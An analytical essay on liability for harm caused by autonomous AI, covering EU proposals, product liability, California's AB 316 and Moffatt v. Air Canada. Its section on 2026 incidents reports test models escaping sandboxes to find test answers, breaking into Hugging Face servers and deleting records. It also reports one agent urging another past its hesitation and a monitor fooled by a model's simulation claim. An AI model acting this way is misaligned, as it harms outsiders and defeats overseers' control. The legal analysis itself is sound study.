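The objections about what robots could do are weaker now than in 2018, when it was reasonable to say that the Parliament overestimated robots. AI agents now finish long pieces of work alone, and it can be hard to find out who is behind them, as the agents on Moltbook showed. The problem that Winfield said didn't exist is now at least plausible.

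This weakens the case against electronic persons less than it might seem. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies assumed a fully autonomous car and still saw no use in making it a legal person. Its objection about money applies to a machine of any ability. So does the warning about shielding, which probably becomes more serious with time, because the more a system decides for itself, the more believable its owner sounds when denying any part in the accident.

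Other obstacles were gaps in the law. The experts noted that electronic persons would have to be able to acquire assets, and that legislatures would first have to decide what legal capacity they have and how they carry out transactions. Legislatures could fill these gaps at any time, so the objection was not permanent.

The claim that harm can be traced to existing persons is the hardest to classify. It holds as well for a very capable agent with a known owner as it did for the robots of 2017, but it fails for a simple program that nobody owns. Autonomy affects the claim only indirectly, because a system that can pay for its own computing power and copy itself is more likely to outlast its owner.

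Such a system might also have fallen outside the 2017 proposal. The European Parliament wanted the definition of a smart robot to take account of several characteristics, including "at least a minor physical support". This characteristic suits a delivery robot but is awkward to apply to an agent that moves between rented servers, although other parts of the resolution cover AI in general.

Between 2017 and 2020, the EU did answer whether a machine should become a legal person so that its victims could be compensated. Its experts and its Parliament both said no, for reasons that do not depend on the machines having limited abilities. They left open who pays when there is no existing person to sue. An electronic person would help in that case only if someone had registered and funded the system in advance, and anyone who released an agent in secret would have done neither. The compensation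 fund in the Parliament's annex could have paid those victims without anyone first having to decide the machine's legal status.

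## How the EU drafted liability rules for autonomous systems

After deciding not to make machines legal persons, the EU still had to settle which people and companies should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. Its experts proposed an answer in 2019, and its Parliament turned much of it into a draft law in 2020. The Commission proposed weaker rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025.

### Operators, human helpers and logs

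The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reserved strict liability for technology that people operate outside private settings and that can typically cause significant harm. In its view, novelty alone did not justify strict liability, because the law should treat victims of similar dangers alike. The experts had in mind vehicles, drones and robots above a certain weight and speed that move among the public. A delivery robot on a pavement would qualify, but a surgical robot probably would not, because few people come near it and the patient has a contract to rely on.

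One of their examples is a factory robot that leaves the building and hits a passer-by because its sensors malfunction. The factory would have to pay even if nobody there had been careless.

An AI agent on a rented server has no weight or speed. Strict liability in Europe also typically covers only physical harm to people or property, so an agent that emptied someone's bank account would probably have fallen outside the rule. The experts named moving machines only "for the time being", which left room to add others.

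The experts would place strict liability on the "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. More than one party can fit that description. The owner of a self-driving car decides where it goes, for example, while a company continuously updates its maps and software. The experts would hold liable whichever of them has more control over the risk. They observed that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of what it does, and that the company updating it may then have more influence than the user. Under the same rule, liability could therefore move from the user to that company as autonomy increased.

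An injured pedestrian can't easily tell which of two companies had more control, so the experts wanted legislatures to name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, this could be the company that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. They also warned that many existing defences assume a human at the controls. For instance, some traffic laws excuse an "unavoidable event", which makes little sense when the person in the driving seat is only a passenger.

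The experts' test of functional equivalence treats a machine like the human helper it replaces. In many countries a business is liable for a helper only if the helper did something wrong, so a court would still need a standard for judging the machine. The experts discussed this in some depth without reaching a final conclusion. They leaned towards using the human standard until machines outperform humans, and after that the performance of comparable machines on the market. On this view, a surgical robot has clearly fallen short if it makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made. If its cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

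The experts also wanted producers to build in logging, an automatic record of what the system did, wherever its usefulness would justify the cost and the intrusion on privacy. If the log is missing or the defendant withholds it, a court would presume that it would have proved the victim's point. Suppose two self-driving cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, then collide. If one owner refuses to hand over her car's log, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go ahead and then went first itself. If the car never kept a log, she still pays, but she can recover the money from its manufacturer. Logs become more valuable as autonomy rises, since there may be no human who can say what happened.

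### Parliament's draft of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems, according to the official summary of Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The request included a draft regulation, which Axel Voss, a German member, had guided through Parliament.

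The draft divided AI systems by risk. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm to life, health or property, as the law firm CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains, and would have to carry insurance. Operators of all other systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. No operator could avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This rule addressed autonomy more directly than anything else in the EU texts.

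The draft also capped strictly liable operators' payments at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If one malfunction left ten people with injuries worth €400,000 each, their claims would total €4 million and each person would receive half. They could still sue for the rest under other laws, such as product liability law. The caps would suit a single robot better than an agent that runs as thousands of copies, because it is unclear whether a court would treat the copies as one system or many.

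In an essay in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone objects that strict liability for every user of a high-risk system, including people with no expertise, may be disproportionate. The objection is fair for consumers, who can do little to control how such a system behaves, but weaker for a company that runs a fleet of robots for profit.

### The 2022 proposal, article by article

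The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) treated autonomy as a problem of evidence and did not adopt strict liability. When a person's carelessness causes an injury through an AI system, the victim may be unable to show how the carelessness led the system to do what it did. The Commission proposed to help victims prove that connection.

Article 1 confined the directive to fault-based claims outside contract. Each country would keep its own definitions of fault and damage, and any rules more generous to victims. Recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then acted, on the ground that a court can trace such harm to the person in the usual way. Frattone thinks this exclusion weakened the directive considerably, because people often follow an AI system's advice without checking it properly.

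Article 3 dealt with access to evidence about high-risk systems, a category it borrowed from the AI Act. Someone who suspected that such a system had injured them would first ask its provider or user for the relevant records. If the provider or user refused, a court could order disclosure, provided the victim had shown that a claim was plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, but the defendant could rebut this presumption.

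Article 4 contained the presumption of a causal link. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, if three conditions held:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the system;
- the system's output, or lack of one, had caused the damage.

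A provider of a high-risk system was at fault only for certain breaches of the AI Act, such as training the system on poor data, designing it so that people could not oversee it effectively, or failing to correct or recall it immediately if it did not comply with the Act. A professional user could be at fault for ignoring the instructions or failing to monitor the system.

For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link. Autonomy and opacity were among the features that could make proof this difficult, so a victim of a highly autonomous system would have qualified for the presumption more easily than a victim of a simple one.

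Article 5, the review clause, would require the Commission to report on two questions it had left out: whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance. The report would be due five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, with a legislative proposal attached "where appropriate". Until then, member states would send the Commission data every year.

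This deferral was better than most because it specified the question, who had to answer it and what evidence they should gather, but it was slow. Member states would have had two years to implement the directive, so the report would have come seven years after the directive took effect, and any strict liability law would have come later still.

### A cleaning robot hits a stroller

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, describes an accident that shows how the presumption would have worked. A fleet of autonomous robots cleans a pedestrian zone while an employee monitors several of them from a control centre. One of the robots drives into a colourful stroller standing in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, damaging the stroller and slightly injuring the baby.

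The Commission's staff list seven possible explanations for the collision. The robot's vision software may have been flawed from the start, or someone may have failed to supply or install an update. The supervisor may not have been paying attention. The cause could also have been a sticker designed to confuse image-recognition software, a jammed sensor or a hacker. Finally, a recent update meant to stop the robot from avoiding obstacles that were not there may have made it ignore a real one.

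Suppose the parents sue the company that runs the fleet, and a court orders it to disclose the robot's logs. Their expert finds that the stroller never appeared on the robot's list of detected objects. The raw sensor data look normal, so jamming is unlikely. But even an expert may be unable to say why the software missed the stroller, and the claim could then fail under existing law.

If the logs also show that the company had not installed a safety update that the instructions required, the company has breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of injury. The update improved obstacle detection, so not having it could easily have influenced the robot, and nobody disputes that the robot hit the stroller. The court would therefore presume that the missing update made the robot overlook the stroller. The company could still escape liability by showing, for example, that the updated software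 also fails to detect the stroller in the same recorded data.

If the company had instead installed every update, maintained the robot, supervised it properly and obeyed any disclosure order, it would owe the parents nothing. Article 4 let a court presume that carelessness had caused the output, but the parents first had to establish the carelessness. Recital 22 describes the fault required as "a human act or omission". Under Article 3, a court could presume this fault only if the company disobeyed a disclosure order.

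The parents could still sue the manufacturer under product liability law. The Commission's staff thought it would not be difficult to show that a robot is unsafe if it crashes into a stationary stroller. But the strict liability that the Expert Group recommended would have let them recover damages from the company without proving fault or a defect.

As systems become more autonomous, the presumption becomes more useful to victims who can invoke it, because it is harder to work out why a system acted as it did. But fewer victims can invoke it, because people do less and so make fewer mistakes for a victim to find. A victim could sometimes use the system's autonomy to show a breach, since a provider would be at fault for selling a high-risk robot that nobody could effectively oversee. This depends on safety law continuing to require human oversight. If legislators dropped the requirement because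 machines had become safer than their supervisors, victims of the remaining accidents could no longer show fault this way.

### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The European Commission compared three options in detail. The first would ease the burden of proof. The second would also impose strict liability on professional operators of certain highly autonomous systems, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, which would ease the burden of proof immediately and leave strict liability and insurance to a later review.

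The Commission had earlier ruled out strict liability for every AI system, whatever its risk, because this would have discouraged investment and often treated victims of AI better than victims of other technology. Insurers might also have been unable to cover such a wide range of systems. The Commission had also declined to decide whether particular kinds of harm, such as immaterial harm, deserve compensation, because national traditions differ and the question is not specific to AI. It had rejected Parliament's idea that operators should have to prove they were not at fault, partly because 54 of the 86 businesses that answered this question in its public consultation disagreed with shifting the burden of proof.

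The Commission waited mainly because systems with the features that create problems for liability law were, it wrote, "mostly not yet on the market", so there were no court cases to learn from. Without knowing how people would use these systems, it thought it could not define precisely which ones should carry strict liability. A vague definition would be especially awkward for compulsory insurance, since a company has to know before it starts trading whether it needs a policy. The Commission also thought that easing the burden of proof might be enough, and that insurers would have better accident data in a few years.

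These were respectable reasons in September 2022, but the argument about definitions was weaker than it looks. The second option included an annex listing the covered products and services, which the Commission could update as technology changed. Legislators could have started with drones and delivery robots, which the Expert Group had named three years earlier, and added others later.

The argument that liability rules could wait because such systems were not yet on the market was also partly circular. The Commission said it aimed to create the legal certainty and public trust "needed for such AI systems to be brought to market". If businesses were holding back because they could not predict their liability, waiting for them to sell the systems before settling it would prolong the problem. By late 2026 the premise was also largely out of date, because agents were completing long tasks unsupervised.

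Cost was not a strong reason for delay. The Commission estimated that its chosen option would add between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU. Strict liability with compulsory insurance would have added between €12.44 million and €37.57 million. Even the highest figure was less than a tenth of one per cent of the €42 billion that Europeans already paid in such premiums. The estimates are rough because there had been almost no accidents to base them on, and they assume that strict liability would cover few products.

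The Commission did not score the review clause as an advantage either. It gave easing the burden of proof 24 points, with or without a later review, and strict liability 21. Strict liability lost one point each for legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, in large part because nobody yet knew which systems it should cover. The Commission accepted that if waiting left a gap in liability, the disadvantages would last until the data had been collected and assessed, but it gave all three options the same score for efficiency.

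The review clause broke the tie for political reasons. It took account of Parliament's request for strict liability and of public opinion. Of the 88 citizens who answered the question, 68 favoured a fully harmonised strict liability regime. Most businesses opposed strict liability, although almost all the small firms that replied individually approved of it. The consultation is a weak guide to opinion in Europe because it drew only 233 responses, all from people who chose to take part.

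### Revision and withdrawal

Work on the directive stopped while the EU finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission's staff circulated an updated text, the *AI Liability Directive* (2024). Most of the changes matched its vocabulary to the Act's, so that a "user" became a "deployer". The change most relevant to autonomy added a separate ground of fault for a deployer that failed to monitor a high-risk system or, where appropriate, to suspend it. This was a modest change, because the 2022 text already covered failure to monitor a system according to its instructions, and it still depended on someone having a duty to monitor the system. The staff left the review clause unchanged, although language models had spread widely in the two years since the earlier text.

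That September, a study for Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal. The study also discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. Voss, again in charge of the file, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a final vote in February 2026. If the directive had taken effect in 2026, the review of strict liability would have been due in 2033.

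On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The withdrawal became official when the EU's Official Journal published it on 6 October 2025.

Observers have offered several explanations, including American pressure, since the announcement came just after a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's approach to regulating AI. Frattone thinks this may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The timing is weak evidence, because the Commission must have prepared its work programme for the whole year before Vance spoke, though earlier pressure could still have mattered.

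The Commission's explanation that there was "no foreseeable agreement" fits the history of the subject. European governments have long struggled to agree on common rules about civil wrongs, and members of Parliament disagreed in December 2024 about whether AI needed any. But negotiations had barely begun, and Poland, which was then chairing the Council of national governments, had said it was interested in continuing. The explanation was therefore a prediction, which nobody could test once the Commission withdrew the proposal.

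Another explanation is that many politicians thought the directive unnecessary once the EU had the AI Act and a new law on defective products. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it. The opinion came after the Commission's announcement, so it can't have caused the decision, though some committee members had probably held that view for a while. These explanations could all be true, and the public record does not show how much weight each deserves.

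Parliament or the national governments could have challenged the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice, but Frattone expected the Court to uphold it as long as the Commission gave adequate reasons. She thinks the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses, because the directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, while companies would still have faced different liability rules in each country.

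### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The directive's companion, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, was adopted and makes manufacturers liable for defective software regardless of fault. It goes further on autonomy than the withdrawn proposal did. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared only after sale if the defect came from software or updates under its control. In the stroller case, the parents could claim for the stroller as well as the baby's injury, because the new directive drops the old one's €500 minimum for property damage.

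The directive's gaps matter most for software agents. According to Verfassungsblog, it covers personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. If an agent pays a customer's savings to a fraudster, or a hiring system rejects applicants because of their race, the victims have to rely on other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, which could matter when someone builds an agent from freely available parts.

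The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It does not cover a company that only operates a robot made by someone else, unless the company has substantially modified the robot. The directive also keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had wanted to deny that defence to manufacturers who could predict that unforeseen developments might occur, which would include the makers of most systems that learn.

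Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and would have to ask the courts to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Even in states that meet the deadline, the 1985 directive will still govern products already on the market by then, so many accidents over the next few years will fall under the old rules.

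### Whether anyone still has to revisit strict liability

Article 5 of the AI Liability Directive never became law, so the Commission has no duty under it to collect data on AI accidents or to report on strict liability for operators. Other laws impose some narrower duties. The 2024 Product Liability Directive requires the Commission to report by 9 December 2030, and every five years after that, on how that directive is working, but those reports cover manufacturers' liability for defects. The Motor Insurance Directive requires a report that covers self-driving cars.

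Neither duty requires the Commission to consider who should pay when a carefully operated cleaning robot injures a child, or when an AI agent loses a stranger's money. There is no longer a deadline for deciding those questions. The Commission may return to them voluntarily, and it indicated in 2025 that it might propose something new. Parliament can also ask for a law again, as it did in 2017 and 2020.

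## What it takes for a rule to keep working as autonomy rises

Any legislature that returns to questions about highly autonomous AI will want rules that still work for later generations of AI. The EU's abandoned presumption of a causal link would have helped fewer victims as AI systems operated with less human involvement, even if its wording never changed.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

A liability rule is coherent under rising autonomy if it continues to compensate victims, and to give someone a reason to prevent harm, as people approve and review less of what a system does. No one appears to have published a standard test for this. The five questions below combine points that scholars and official bodies have made separately:

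1. Whom does the rule address?
2. Can that party change the outcome?
3. Can a victim prove what the rule requires?
4. Does that party have anything to pay or lose?
5. Does the rule reward making systems more autonomous?

The questions about control and money come mainly from Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The designer of an AI agent, the company that offers it and the customer who uses it may all contribute to the same harm. Kolt suggests dividing liability among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The question about proof comes from the Expert Group's argument for logs and the European Commission's argument for presumptions.

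The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, raises the question about rewards. Under agency law, the law on people who act for others, a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Oliver warns that operators of AI could then "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". By contrast, the European Commission says that under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model's level of autonomy can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings its provider extra duties. The Commission calls its views on AI agents "only preliminary".

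Legislators can ease a problem of proof with a presumption, and they can require insurance in case the liable party can't pay. A rule is harder to repair when it addresses a role that no one fills any more, because legislators then have to find someone else for it to address.

### Why neutral or recent wording is not enough

Lawyers often recommend technology-neutral rules, which name no technology. Neutral wording keeps a rule working when new products appear, but not when humans play a smaller role. For example, "Anyone who carelessly damages another person's property must pay" names no technology, but it doesn't help victims when nobody has been careless. A rule that makes the registered operator of a self-driving car pay for its accidents works even when no human drives, although it names a technology.

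Even an up-to-date rule can fail. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one legal advantage of using more autonomous systems. But Srinivasan, in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that laws like this one assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. Companies already deploy systems in which one agent splits up a job and passes the parts to agents from other companies. AB 316 stops all of those companies from blaming the AI, but it does not determine which of them must pay for the harm.

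### One accident at four stages of autonomy

A travel company asks an AI agent to find out what is slowing its website. The agent traces the problem to a stranger's home server, which is infected with a virus that is flooding the site with requests. The agent guesses the server's password, logs in and wipes the disk. The owner, a retired teacher, pays a specialist €4,000 to recover her family photographs. The versions of this story below differ only in how humans are involved.

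**A human approves each step.** An employee sees that the agent is about to log in to a machine the company does not own and erase it, and he clicks "approve". A reasonable employee would have refused, and approving the step without reading it would also be careless. The teacher therefore has a good claim in negligence, and the company is legally responsible for what its employee did.

**A human supervises.** The agent no longer asks for permission, but an employee watches a summary of its work and can stop it. Wiping the disk takes a few seconds. The teacher has to show that a reasonable supervisor would have stopped the agent in time, or that the company was careless to let it log in to outside machines at all. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor because of their speed and scale. He also cites the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson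 Price, who find it somewhat circular to ask humans to check systems built to outperform humans.

**Nobody reviews the agent, but its principal is known.** The company sets the task on Friday and reads the report on Monday. It chose a well-tested agent, followed the instructions and told the agent to stay within the company's own systems. The company has probably breached no duty, unless a court decides that leaving such an agent alone for a weekend is careless in itself. The teacher's best claim is now against the manufacturer, whose liability for a defective product does not depend on whether anyone was watching the agent. The EU's product liability directive covers her loss because the server held family photographs, but it would give no claim to a business whose work server the agent had wiped.

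This stage becomes harder if the travel company's agent hands the job to a second company's security agent, which calls on a third company's agent. Srinivasan points out that no human chose this combination. Courts can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but they need a record of what each agent passed to the next, and most such systems don't keep one. Without that record, the teacher would have no way to prove her case against any of the many possible defendants.

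**The agent is an orphan AI.** The travel company has gone out of business, but its agent still runs on server time that the company paid for in advance. Kolt notes that an agent's authority can end when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to its acting on the principal's behalf. A human agent would probably notice that the office had closed and the salary had stopped, but the program keeps working. The teacher may be unable to find either the manufacturer or whoever should have switched the agent off.

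| Stage | Negligence | Agency law | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each step | Works, because the approval was careless | Works, because the employee acts for the company | Works if the product was defective, but she hardly needs it |
| A human supervises | Weakens, because she must show that careful supervision would have prevented the damage | Works only if the supervisor was careless | Works if she can prove a defect |
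| Nobody reviews, principal known | Stops working if the company took reasonable care | Stops working, because the AI is not a legal agent | Works if she can prove a defect and the manufacturer has no defence |
| Orphan AI | Stops working unless she can find someone who carelessly left it running | Stops working, because there is no principal | Works only if she can find a manufacturer that supplied it commercially |

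Negligence and agency law fail at the third stage, even though the principal is still easy to find, because both depend on something a human did. Product liability keeps working longer because it depends on the machine's performance. It fails when there is no commercial manufacturer to sue, which could happen at any stage if someone builds an agent from free software.

### Where agency law runs out

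Agency law may not help the teacher at the third stage, even though courts developed it for people who delegate work they cannot watch. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons or organisations that can have rights and duties. Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not claim that it applies to AI directly.

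A court could still borrow the rules of agency law. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable if the agent had authority for the wrongful act or if the principal approved it afterwards. A principal is also liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Neither rule would help the teacher, because the travel company chose its agent carefully and told it to leave other people's systems alone. The carelessness rule also covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

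Agency law also tries to prevent harm, which principals do by giving agents incentives, monitoring them and punishing disloyalty. Kolt finds problems with applying each of these to AI:

- An AI agent does not necessarily care about money, so neither a bonus nor a fine need affect it. Oliver adds that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Often the agent is also not disloyal but incompetent, which no bonus would cure.
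- People can't keep up with fast agents, and AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch.
- Dismissal works only if the principal can shut the agent down without large losses and the agent does not resist. Prison and disgrace mean nothing to it.

Anthropic later found an example of the problem with AI monitors in its September 2026 assessment, which tested whether its new monitors would have caught the break-ins by its models. Those that block actions live would have caught them reliably. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

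These are good reasons not to rely on deterring the AI itself. They are much weaker objections to a rule for companies, which care about money and can decide what their agents may do. Kolt therefore wants liability for developers, deployers and users, along with logs and identifiers that make agents' activities visible. He also warns that such rules can backfire. For example, agency law expects more care from an agent with special skills. If courts applied this to AI, a large developer might avoid building specialised agents, such as one for medicine, and leave them to smaller companies that would make them less safely.

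In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues that Kolt's answer works only while there is a responsible human to make visible. He uses a distinction that Joel Leibo and other Google DeepMind researchers drew in 2025 between orphan AI and escaped AI, which acts beyond its owner's control. Brensing thinks classical liability leaves a gap in both cases, and he recommends a limited form of legal personhood.

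A strict liability rule would work for an escaped AI, because it still has an owner, who may have been able to contain it and can usually pay damages. Only an orphaned AI leaves nobody to hold liable. An escaped AI could later become orphaned, which is a reason to make owners liable for escapes before that happens.

### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

The 2026 break-ins were escapes of this kind, at the third stage of the teacher's story. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning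 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. If liability depended on control, as in Oliver's reading of agency law, the lack of human direction would help the company avoid liability.

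A negligence claim would focus instead on what OpenAI could have prevented. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent getting disallowed internet access and using an improvised message board to reach other agents. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May discovery was, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. A lawyer arguing that the later intrusion was foreseeable would start with those events.

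Anthropic's cases raise the question of whom to sue. The contractor Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either could have checked the connection or watched the logs. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible for a safety review but does not settle who is liable. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human taking part. In one incident the model deleted a real company's records, much as the agent in the example wiped the teacher's disk.

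Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend), but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. This could affect a lawsuit, because an unchecked internet connection suggests human carelessness, while reckless behaviour by a model suggests a defective product. European product liability law would not cover the damage to these companies' business systems.

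In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test instead of the developer. It ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's model took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's model was also involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A victim would have to choose between the institute, which ran the agent and gave it that access, and the company that made it.

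All these organisations could be named, could have taken more precautions and could presumably pay. A victim's main difficulty would have been proof. Hugging Face detected its intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace the activity to its own models until 20 July. Anthropic's first report covered three organisations, and the two it had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dates from January, in August while collecting records for outside reviewers. These victims learned who was responsible because the developers investigated themselves and published what they found.

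Developers may not always disclose incidents involving their agents. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The story, which Reuters based on a research publication and two sources, came out only around the start of September. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

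### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The EU's AI Act could require developers to prevent such escapes, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption does not cover testing in the real world. Its wording leaves unclear whether it covers a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but reaches the real world by accident.

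Before the incidents became public, Pistillo (2025) concluded in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company's internal use of its own AI can fall under the Act, because the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt, and testing before internal use begins arguably is too. On this reading, a developer whose model escaped during a test could reasonably argue that the Act did not apply, and would have a stronger argument if it ran the test outside the EU.

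The European Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption proved that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

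Uuk's reading fits the exemption's purpose better. Legislators had reason to leave laboratory work alone while a model could hurt outsiders only after its release. More capable agents can now hurt outsiders before release, and a court could exempt the test itself but not what the agent did to outsiders. A broad exemption would also reward developers for keeping their most capable systems in-house. OpenAI says the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that it never planned to release. Still, Uuk's reading is an argument about purpose, and Lagodinsky is right that companies need to know whether the exemption applies before they run a test.

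The Commission began talks with both companies before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Its AI Office later sent them formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. A fine of that size would give developers a strong reason to contain their tests, but it would not pay for a victim's repairs.

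### The case for leaving the law as it is

A responsible organisation can be named in each of these cases, so a lawyer might reasonably conclude that courts need no new doctrine yet. Negligence law may even work better after a scandal. In early 2026 a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected a model to break out of a test and attack a stranger, but it would struggle to argue that now. Courts can also judge an agent's actions by the standard they would apply to a human's, without deciding what the agent intended. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If courts adopted that principle, they could close most of the gap at the third stage without new legislation.

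This is a strong argument against using the 2026 incidents to justify a new legal status for AI, but a weaker reason to do nothing. The known cases are the ones somebody managed to trace, so they would include a known principal even if many other cases did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also had detailed records of what their agents did, and staff to search them. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A small business that rents an agent for a weekend may keep no records, and nobody searches an orphan AI's records on a victim's behalf.

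Naming a defendant also answers only the first of the five questions. At the third stage, the teacher knows which travel company's agent wiped her disk, but she still loses a negligence claim if the company was careful. A court could help her by extending the principle that Ayres and Balkin propose, but she would have to pay to litigate a €4,000 claim to find out whether it would.

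## Making people and companies answer for AI they do not control

A careful company can escape a negligence claim over an agent that nobody was watching. Legislators and judges can change that by no longer making control a condition of liability, while keeping every duty on a person or company rather than the AI. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to do this, and California has enacted one.

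### The excuse that the AI acted by itself

California's Assembly gave final approval to AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, by 78 votes to none in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). No defendant was known to have won with this argument, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators. Its one example of a defendant who had tried the argument was Air Canada.

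That dispute began when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022 and Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline later refused Moffatt a refund because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers noted that the airline denied liability for what its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots, told people, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A BBC article that the Senate analysis quotes attributes this phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of what the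 argument implied. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Moffatt still had to prove negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. The decision was easy because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly would have a better defence, and AB 316 would not bar it.

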